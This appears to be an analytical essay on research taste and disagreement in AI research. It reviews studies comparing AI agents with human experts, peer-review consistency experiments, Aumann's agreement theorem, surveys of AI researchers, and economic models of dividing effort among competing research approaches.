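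Claude Opus 5.5 did so, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were only eight tasks and a model's multiplier could be many times higher on one than on another. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier was 1.6, but its interval included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

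Opus 5.5 was much faster than the experts, but by the end of the 40 hours its improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 14% larger than the best expert's. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results have taken more than 14 months to double. This difference matters for forecasts of AI progress that use the three-month figure.

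Jaffe and Sherburn mention a large variance among the experts but don't report how far apart two experts on the same task were. That figure would help show how much difference one person's taste makes.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts began by repeating the same training run to see how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

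Chance also limits prediction, because the same experiment can give a different result the second time. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. They measured the errors relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Repeating identical experiments showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures. Sutskever's refusal to drop a good idea after one bad experiment is therefore reasonable, although chance can just as easily produce a misleading success.

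All eight tasks came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of this drop, and the experts never tried the harder version. But a drop is what we would expect if the models depend heavily on quick, reliable feedback.

The tasks also didn't require much invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the published literature in those or in the experts' submissions. Most of the experts combined known methods in a new way.

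### Choosing the approach

A researcher starting a new project has to choose both a problem and a way to attack it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and asked them to propose new projects. The team then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

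An AI judge compared the ideas in the papers and proposals on five features: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rare matches counted more than common ones. The AI proposals reached about 18% of the human level on average.

The 18% is a share of the human level, not of all the good ideas. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when the judge compares them with each other, and it was only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. Even people who work on the same subject seldom choose the same approach. After weighting, the AI proposals covered about 2% of the features of the human papers. Each group of agents wrote only 300 proposals, while some areas had thousands of papers. But the agents still didn't reach the human level when they produced up to 17 times as many proposals.

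The agents matched researchers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches. In one example, the problem was the delay when a computer has to load parts of a large model into memory. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse the parts it had used recently. An AI agent proposed predicting which parts the model would need next, without retraining it. That is also a sensible idea, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the agent has poor research taste.

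Zhong and colleagues therefore asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 192 human papers and AI proposals without telling them which were which. The reviewers gave the human papers 71 out of 100 for expected success and the AI proposals 50. Proposals with no human counterpart scored slightly lower, at 47. This suggests that most of them were weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

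I would put more weight on these ratings if somebody had carried out the proposals, because the reviewers were making the same kind of prediction that the experts in Wen and colleagues' study found hard. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as the work of AI, which may have affected their scores. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, which suggests that resembling human research doesn't make a proposal good.

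TasteVal and IdeaTaste test different skills, which could explain why they seem to contradict each other. In TasteVal, somebody has already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success, and the model can correct its mistakes after each experiment. In IdeaTaste, the agent has to choose the approach and never sees a result. A model could be excellent at finding the best mixture of web pages for training an LLM without ever proposing a different kind of system that might learn better from video. Zhong and colleagues also didn't test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which might have done better than the models they used.

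*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether AI agents can choose among their own ideas. Six models each read seven recent papers. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, ranked them, and estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold they had set. Other AI agents then ran nearly all of the 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and three AI auditors judged which had been most valuable.

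An agent's first choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, so the agents' advantage over chance may not reflect taste. The difference between the two methods was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first, and then ranked them near the top.

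The agents' forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while using the overall pass rate for every experiment gave 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals predicted the results about as well as the agent that had designed them. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and AI models did all the judging, so we can't tell from this study whether people would choose better.

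### Judging finished papers

Researchers disagree a good deal even after the experiments are over. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

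| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | about 51% |

If two committees each accept a share p of the papers at random, they will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so random choices would have led them to disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees did better than chance, disagreeing about a third less often, but a different set of reviewers would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

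Some of these papers were borderline, and the 2021 figure falls to 16% if a committee's marginal decisions don't count as disagreements. But the committees were even less consistent about the papers they liked best. One chose 29 for special attention at the conference and the other chose 25, with three in common. Random choices would have had about one paper in common.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to work out how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

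score = quality on which reviewers agree + how generous the reviewer is + the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

After differences in generosity were removed, the other two parts contributed almost equally to the remaining variation in scores, so about half of that variation was personal opinion.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. This is probably right, though accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a paper's value.

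Researchers also have trouble judging their own finished work, even though they have spent months on it and know the results, while the experts comparing ideas had only nine minutes for each pair. Beygelzimer and colleagues summarise a survey by Rastogi and colleagues of people who submitted papers to the 2021 conference. The typical author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, compared with the half expected from random rankings.

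Judging a paper is different from judging a research direction. A reviewer examines finished work and partly assesses how new, careful and clear it is. Someone choosing a direction has to predict results that don't exist yet, as well as the money, computers and people that will be available over many years. Two reviewers who agree on whether a paper's method will work elsewhere can still disagree about the paper because they value different things.

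### What this means for large strategic bets

None of these studies tests the kind of decision LeCun made when he left Meta to work on world models. TasteVal gives a researcher at most five days, whereas most of LeCun's field took more than 20 years to accept his convolutional networks.

Research leaders may choose directions better than chance even if they can't predict which individual ideas will work. A direction contains many ideas, and it can succeed even if most of them fail. Someone could be bad at predicting which of two training methods will score higher and still be right that neural networks will improve as computing gets cheaper. The second prediction depends on a long trend, while the winner of a close comparison may depend on small details or chance.

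But the studies do give us reason to be sceptical when a leader's main argument is their own intuition. People usually learn to judge well by making many predictions and quickly finding out which were wrong. A researcher on one of TasteVal's tasks can do this dozens of times a week. The head of a laboratory may make five large bets in a career, and may never find out what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere.

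Even an excellent record of such bets is fairly weak evidence of skill. If 100 people each guess at random on five bets with even odds, about 19 of them will get at least four right. We are much more likely to hear from those 19 than from the other 81. Sutskever's unusually good record is a reason to take his present idea seriously, but we can't infer much from it about how likely the idea is to work, particularly while he keeps it secret.

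A company could learn more about its leaders' judgement from medium-sized projects that last a few months. Before each project, it would have to write down each leader's probability of success and define success. It would also need to run some projects that its leaders expected to fail, because otherwise it wouldn't discover which good ideas they had turned down.

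## Why do researchers with the same evidence reach different views?

In theory, two rational people who start from the same assumptions should agree once each fully knows the other's opinion. AI researchers don't meet these conditions. Companies keep some of the best evidence private, and researchers interpret the public evidence using different ideas about how intelligence works and how much to trust tests. Careers, money and colleagues probably matter too, but there is less evidence about how much.

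### When two people have to agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give a claim the same probability if two conditions hold:

- They have a common prior. Before either of them learned anything, they would have given every possibility the same probability.
- Their present probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

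Researchers can have different information. Suppose Anna and Ben have a coin that may be biased, and they treat every possible chance of heads as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Anna sees heads, so she gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. Ben sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

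The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given Anna and Ben's common knowledge. Anna's private information divides these situations into groups, and she knows which group she is in. Her probability for the claim must be the same in every group, say q₁, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. The claim's probability across the whole set must then also be q₁. The same reasoning gives q₂ for Ben. But they share a prior, so they must give the claim the same probability across the whole set, and q₁ = q₂.

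Common knowledge requires more than two people knowing each other's probabilities, as an example adapted from one of Aumann's shows. Somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is the 1 or the 4. Anna learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Anna gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, yet they still disagree. Their probabilities aren't common knowledge, because Ben doesn't know that Anna knows his. As far as he can tell, the card could be the 3, and then she would think he might have seen the 4.

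If they say their figures aloud, they soon agree. When Ben says 1/3, Anna learns that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, she would now be certain that the claim was false. She still says 1/2, so Ben can rule out the 3 as well, and he moves to 1/2.

Real conversations seldom go on long enough to produce agreement. Aumann also considers people who toss a coin several times without knowing how many tosses the other person had. Three heads in four tosses lead to the same estimate, 2/3, as one head in one toss, so someone who hears "2/3" can't tell how many tosses it is based on. The theorem implies that they will agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates, but one exchange may not be enough.

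### Which conditions fail in AI research?

A researcher at a frontier laboratory may tell an academic that she gives some claim an 80% probability, but not be allowed to say whether her figure comes from one unpublished experiment or fifty. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data on how much AI already contributes to AI research, such as companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to the laboratories. Aumann's argument requires the two people to trust each other's figures, and the academic may also suspect that the researcher inflated hers for promotional reasons.

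Some evidence is hard to share even when nobody wants to keep it secret. Much research skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. Someone who has trained hundreds of models may sense that a bad result comes from a bug, but can't pass this sense on in a paper. A colleague then has to decide how much to trust it, which is hard because people with poor judgement can feel just as sure.

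The common prior is also doubtful. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily about probabilities, which could mean they started from different assumptions. But he offered another explanation, that each may think the other has made a systematic error. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may ignore information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already believe.

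Some evidence suggests that AI researchers start from different general views of what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and took the risks more seriously.

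These groups overlap. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both.

Field also asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 3.57 for safety researchers, 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and about 10% of the people Field invited replied. The results don't show why the groups' answers differed.

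Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle the argument.

### The same test score, read in two ways

Now suppose Anna and Ben are AI researchers, and each gives a 50% probability to the claim "scaling generalises", meaning that larger models will cope with problems unlike those in their training. A new model then gets a strong score on a difficult test. The rule for revising a probability is:

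odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Ben thinks the model had a 60% chance of a strong score if scaling generalises and a 15% chance if it doesn't. His ratio is 4, so his odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%.

Anna suspects that the developers trained the model with this test in mind, which would make a strong score likely either way, so her ratio is only 1.2. Her odds go from 1:1 to 1.2:1, and her probability rises to 55%.

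Both researchers did the arithmetic correctly and started at 50%, but they didn't have the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires. A common prior would have to cover everything relevant, including how companies prepare for tests.

More scores of the same kind could drive them further apart. Suppose Anna thinks there is a two-thirds chance that developers train for every test like this one, which would guarantee a strong score each time. If they don't, she accepts Ben's figures. This gives her the ratio of 1.2 for the first score. After five strong scores, Ben is at 99.9%, if he treats the tests as independent. Anna is back down to 51%, because she is now 98% sure that developers train for these tests and so sees the scores as almost no evidence about scaling.

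Earlier theorems had shown that people's beliefs converge if they see enough evidence and know how likely each piece would be if a given claim were true. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008) proved in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* that even a tiny uncertainty about those likelihoods can leave people's beliefs far apart, however much evidence they see.

Anna and Ben would come closer to agreement with a test they both trust, perhaps one that outsiders write after the model has finished training. If the model scored well on the original test and then on the trusted one, and both researchers gave the second score a likelihood ratio of 4, Ben would go from 80% to 94% and Anna from 55% to 83%. The gap between them would fall from 25 percentage points to 11.

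Suspicions like Anna's have some basis. Sarma and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 supplied a missing answer option 57% of the time on a popular multiple-choice test, which suggests it might have seen the questions before. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model in a public ranking but released a substantially different one. Access to the FrontierMath answers doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but it is enough for two reasonable people to choose different likelihood ratios.

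### Laboratories and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether AI would automate AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities or designs a better successor. They found another eight through conference workshops. The remaining ten came through professional contacts and earlier interviewees, whom the team asked to suggest people who might disagree with their own views.

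Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier laboratory and four had left one. Nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits.

Most of the current laboratory staff saw a fairly clear path of steady improvements from today's systems to automated AI research. Academics' opinions varied more, but several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Former laboratory staff were divided. Exceptions to this pattern included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

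The disagreement was mostly about difficulty, since only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise one in advance.

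Interviewees gave several explanations for the divide. A former laboratory researcher said people inside had seen how quickly models improved and had watched repeated arguments against further progress turn out to be false. Laboratory staff also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss automated research. Some acknowledged that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for a laboratory.

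Sceptics pointed to money. Laboratories have to please investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

Academics also described pressures in the other direction, from their field's long history of broken promises and from peer review, which rewards criticism. The same professor who saw no obstacle to automation said that, in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said a person could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better and better successors at an increasing rate.

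These explanations come from people who are part of the disagreement, and the study can't show which are right. If working in a laboratory were enough to make people confident, former staff should be confident too. Their views were mixed, which counts slightly against that explanation, but there were only four of them, and doubters may be more likely to leave.

The sample wasn't random and was too small to estimate how common each opinion is. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, while everyone from the frontier laboratories was a research scientist, so seniority could explain part of the difference between the groups. One researcher developed all the categories for analysing the interviews, and nobody checked them independently.

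Claude then classified each interviewee's position for the charts that compare the groups. The example prompt that Field and colleagues published also includes the type of organisation the person works for. If the prompt for the question about a clear path did too, Claude might have read an ambiguous answer as more confident when it came from a laboratory employee. The study also gives two figures for one result. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies increasingly to keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the main text, half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal. Some of the others gave conditional answers, which may explain the difference.

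In Field's earlier survey, academics and people in industry gave very similar answers about existing methods, which also suggests that the divide is not between companies and universities in general. Perhaps few of the industry respondents worked at a frontier laboratory. If so, the survey is compatible with the interviews, and the cause of the divide is particular to frontier laboratories.

### Do they disagree about values?

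People can also disagree about AI because they want different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this in *Why They Disagree*, using nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, including many with leading AI researchers.

Two language models, Claude and one from DeepSeek, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects on people. They then broke each argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but hadn't stated.

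The team paired every optimistic conclusion about a subject with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. It then used the models to assess whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. If not, the team used the models to look for premises that contradicted each other and to pick out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Yet Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Their disagreement on the podcast came partly from different views on whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable.

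If people were equally likely to disagree about every premise, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of all premises. In the debates about human extinction and about jobs, the shares were very different:

| Type of premise | Extinction: premises | Extinction: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
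| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Guests therefore disagreed mainly about how AI works and what will happen. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in a third debate, about AI companions, though the difference was not statistically significant. People in that debate disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

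Guests may not have talked about their values because they took them for granted. The models had to supply 42.5% of the value premises, so the result depends partly on how accurate those guesses were. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the extraction, but language models also decided which arguments conflicted and classified each disagreement. Koçak and colleagues note that opposing experts argued directly for months in a Forecasting Research Institute project, which also pointed to disagreement about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

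The study is about AI's risks rather than research directions, and it doesn't claim to explain why the speakers hold their views. A dispute about whether world models will outperform LLMs probably involves values even less than a dispute about risks does. The small share of disagreements about present facts may also understate the role of private evidence. Podcast guests can't reveal their employers' secrets, so a disagreement that comes from private evidence would probably look like a disagreement about a forecast.

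### Which causes have evidence behind them?

Private evidence must explain some of the disagreement, since companies have data that others can't see, but it can't explain all of it. LeCun and Sutskever both worked for years inside companies that build LLMs, and both still doubt that scaling is enough. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

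Different starting theories are the most likely explanation for disagreements like these. Field found that certain beliefs about AI go together, and Koçak and colleagues found that opponents often differ in their causal beliefs. Neither study shows which belief came first. For example, the least worried experts in Field's survey knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Learning about those ideas may have made the other experts more worried, or experts who were already worried may have sought the ideas out.

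The evidence for selection into organisations comes mostly from interviewees' own accounts, but selection could produce a large divide without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers believe that the path to AGI is clear. If 20% of the believers and 5% of the others join a frontier laboratory, the laboratory will have 60 believers and 35 doubters. Believers will then make up 63% of the laboratory but about 27% of the researchers outside it.

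Colleagues probably also influence each other. Interviewees said that people with the same kind of employer tended to think alike, but this would also happen if people who already agreed ended up at the same kind of employer. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. Agreement among close colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately.

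The financial incentives exist, but it is hard to show that they change what researchers believe, since they may only affect what companies say in public. Laboratory staff who were interviewed anonymously still tended to see a clear path, which suggests that most of them were sincere. Sincerity does not rule out the influence of incentives such as owning shares in the company.

The effect of career investment is mostly conjecture, because none of the surveys and interviews described here measured whether AI researchers with more at stake are slower to change their minds. A researcher who has spent 20 years on one method might find excuses for its failures, particularly if the available computers happen to suit it, as Hooker's hardware lottery describes. But people also stay with a method that long because they had good reasons to believe in it. Researchers can give up an idea they like when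 the results are clear, as Jelinek's speech group did when it hoped that grammar would help and accepted that it didn't.

A fairly simple study could separate some of these causes. Researchers would give probabilities for a few specific claims before joining a laboratory and again a year later, as would a similar group who stayed at universities. If the new employees were more confident than the university group before they started, that would be evidence of selection. If they became more confident only afterwards, the cause would more likely be what they had seen at the laboratory, their colleagues or their pay.

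## How should effort be divided among competing approaches?

Researchers who disagree about which approach will work tend to pursue different ones, and this can help a field even if most of the dissenters are wrong. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of how to divide the effort. In these models, it is often best to put most people on the most promising approach and a few on the others. The right split is harder to determine in AI, because competing approaches may fail for the same reason and a fair test can be extremely expensive.

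### Why not put everyone on the favourite?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) tells a story about chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess at the structure by building models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that the photographs give each chemist the better chance, so all the chemists use them, and they still haven't found the structure.

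Suppose ten researchers can choose between method A and method B. If n people work on a method, its chance of success is:

A: 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−n/2))

B: 0.3 × (1 − 2^(−n/2))

No amount of effort can raise A's chance of success above 60% or B's above 30%. Every two people who join a method close half the remaining gap to its limit, so the first few add the most. We also assume the two methods are independent, so whether one succeeds doesn't change the other's chance.

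With all ten people on A, the chance of success is 58.1%. Moving three of them to B lowers A's chance to 54.7% but gives B a chance of 19.4%. The probability that at least one method works is then:

1 − (1 − 0.547) × (1 − 0.194) ≈ 0.635

No other division gives the group a better chance of success. Researchers who choose a method only by how promising it is will miss this division, because they ignore how many people are already working on each method. If nine people are on A, a tenth raises the group's chance by 0.8 percentage points by joining them and by 3.7 points by starting work on B, even though B is only half as promising.

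A researcher can therefore believe that A is more likely to work and still have a good reason to work on B. Kitcher points out that this makes sense only for someone who cares about what the whole community discovers. A chemist who only wants to be right personally should work on the better-supported idea.

### Credit and honest disagreement

Kitcher also suggests that ambition might lead researchers to divide their effort when high-mindedness does not. Suppose there is a prize for the method that works first, and everyone using that method has an equal chance of winning it. If both methods work, each is equally likely to be first. With all ten people on A, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize. Someone who moves to B has a 6.3% chance, because she is the only one using it. A second person who moved to B would have a lower chance than if he stayed on A. The group therefore ends up with nine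 people on A and one on B, which raises its chance of success to 61.1% and achieves a little over half of the possible improvement.

If the prize for B were 50% larger than the prize for A, three people would move to B, giving the best division. Kleinberg and Oren argue more generally, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, that a community can produce more when some questions get more credit than they seem to deserve.

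Science already has a prize of this kind in the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and little or nothing to anyone who makes it later. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of dividing people among research programmes. Society usually gains little when somebody makes the same discovery again, so it has little reason to reward them. The rule therefore gives researchers who expect to come second in a crowded field a reason to try something else.

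Ambition works less well when a method needs several people to make much progress. Suppose three people can reach a method's full potential, but one reaches only 26% of it and two reach 74%. If one person leaves A, that person has a 5.4% chance of the prize, compared with 6% for staying, so nobody leaves. If two leave together, each has a 7.8% chance. A third will then follow, and the group's chance of success rises from 60% to 72%. Kitcher concludes that a field may benefit from laboratory directors who take their staff with them when they change direction.

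Honest disagreement can spread researchers across methods even without a prize. If three of the ten researchers in the original example wrongly think B is the better method, the group will reach the best division by accident. The group does better than it would with everyone on A as long as between one and six people choose B.

Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move a continent. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea, which turned out to be right. Kitcher is also glad that Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Priestley was wrong, but chemistry lost very little by having a few people give the theory a last chance.

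Prizes also have drawbacks. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens implicitly assume published findings will replicate, although the priority rule discourages people from trying to replicate them. Credit can also attract people to the same fashionable idea, and in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) Strevens himself looked for ways the rule might fail.

### Testing several approaches at once

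Starting several approaches and dropping most of them may be the cheapest way to choose one. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson considered when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects with the same goal. He thought the case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

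Suppose each design is equally likely to cost $60 million or $100 million to complete, and the Air Force can find out which by building a prototype for $5 million. With one prototype, the expected total is $85 million. With two, the Air Force can choose the cheaper design, and the expected total falls to $80 million because there is only a one in four chance that both are expensive. A third prototype saves only as much as it costs, and a fourth raises the expected total. If each prototype cost $15 million, the Air Force should build only one.

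All of this depends on learning a lot early. If a prototype didn't reveal the final cost, the Air Force would be paying for extra prototypes without choosing any better. When early work reduces the uncertainty, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* even allows for developing several systems completely and testing them before choosing one to produce.

### Which approach should come first?

Sometimes there is only enough money for one project at a time, so someone has to choose the order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem that he named after Pandora. She has several closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. She can stop at any time and keeps only the best reward she has found.

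Weitzman gives each box an index, z, that solves this equation:

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

X is the reward in the box, and E means the average over everything the box might contain. The right-hand side is how much the box would add, on average, for someone who already had a reward of z. The index is therefore the value of z at which opening the box would only just be worth the cost. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest index each time, and stop when she has a reward larger than the index of every remaining closed box.

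Suppose project A has a 50% chance of producing 100, project B has a 20% chance of producing 240, and a failure produces nothing. Each costs 15. Then:

A: 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70

B: 15 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 165

Pandora should start with B, even though A is slightly better by itself. A alone is worth 50 − 15 = 35 on average, and B alone is worth 48 − 15 = 33. If she starts with A, she will want to try B even if A produces 100, so she will always pay 30. If she starts with B and it succeeds, she can stop and save the cost of A. The best reward averages 88 in either order, so starting with B yields an average of 61 after costs, and starting with A yields 58.

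In Weitzman's own example, the searcher should try the safer technology second, even though it is cheaper and faster to develop and has a higher average reward. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that the result of the safer technology wouldn't change what the searcher does next. Starting with the riskier technology is worth only slightly more, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with the safer one.

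B comes first only because its success would be worth so much more, so this isn't a general argument for trying long shots first. If success in either project were worth 100, B's index would fall to 25 and A would come first. When every success is worth the same, Weitzman's rule is to start with the project that has the highest probability of success per dollar. Someone who wants a company to try world models before further scaling therefore has to argue that world models would achieve something more valuable, such as a system that learns from much less data, and not merely that they are neglected.

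Pandora's rule also assumes that she can afford to open the second box. If she has money for only one, she should choose A.

### Can researchers share too much?

A field can also abandon a good approach because everybody sees the same discouraging results. Zollman (2007) studied this with a computer simulation. In a medical version, a group of doctors chooses between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.

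In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she currently prefers. She then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with. Doctors get evidence about the new drug only when at least one of them uses it, so if they all go back to the old one, nobody will discover the mistake. This can easily happen, because a drug that works for 50.1% of patients will help fewer than 500 out of 1,000 almost half the time.

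When all the doctors shared their results, they agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the wrong drug, because an unlucky series of results reached everyone at once. When each doctor shared results with only two neighbours, some doctors missed the bad news, kept using the new drug, and eventually produced enough evidence to persuade the others. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that stubbornness could also keep doctors from abandoning the better drug. But stubborn doctors who also shared little information never reached agreement. He concluded that a variety of opinions is useful only if it eventually ends.

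Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) repeated the simulations with different numbers and found that limiting communication rarely helps. It improved accuracy only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the options were nearly equal. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, full sharing led to the better drug in 99.12% of simulations and took an average of 20 rounds. Doctors who heard from only two neighbours always found it, but they needed 1,977 rounds.

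Rosenstock and colleagues also think a field has better remedies. It can keep some people working on the less popular option, or demand more data before it gives up on a theory, and still share every result. That seems right, and it weakens one possible defence of secrecy at AI companies, because an unpopular approach can survive without anybody hiding evidence from its critics. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that variety can delay agreement on a theory that works.

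The organisation theorist James March described a similar problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploration means trying uncertain alternatives, and exploitation means improving what already works. Exploitation usually produces results sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to do more and more of it, and they may become extremely good at something that was never their best option.

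In March's simulation, an organisation has a set of official beliefs. Employees adopt them, while the official beliefs move towards those of the employees who are right more often. The organisation ends up knowing more if its employees adopt the official beliefs slowly, because it has longer to learn from them. If employees adopt them quickly, moderate staff turnover helps by bringing in people who still think differently. A frontier laboratory might therefore have reason to worry if new researchers all came to share its leaders' opinions within a few months.

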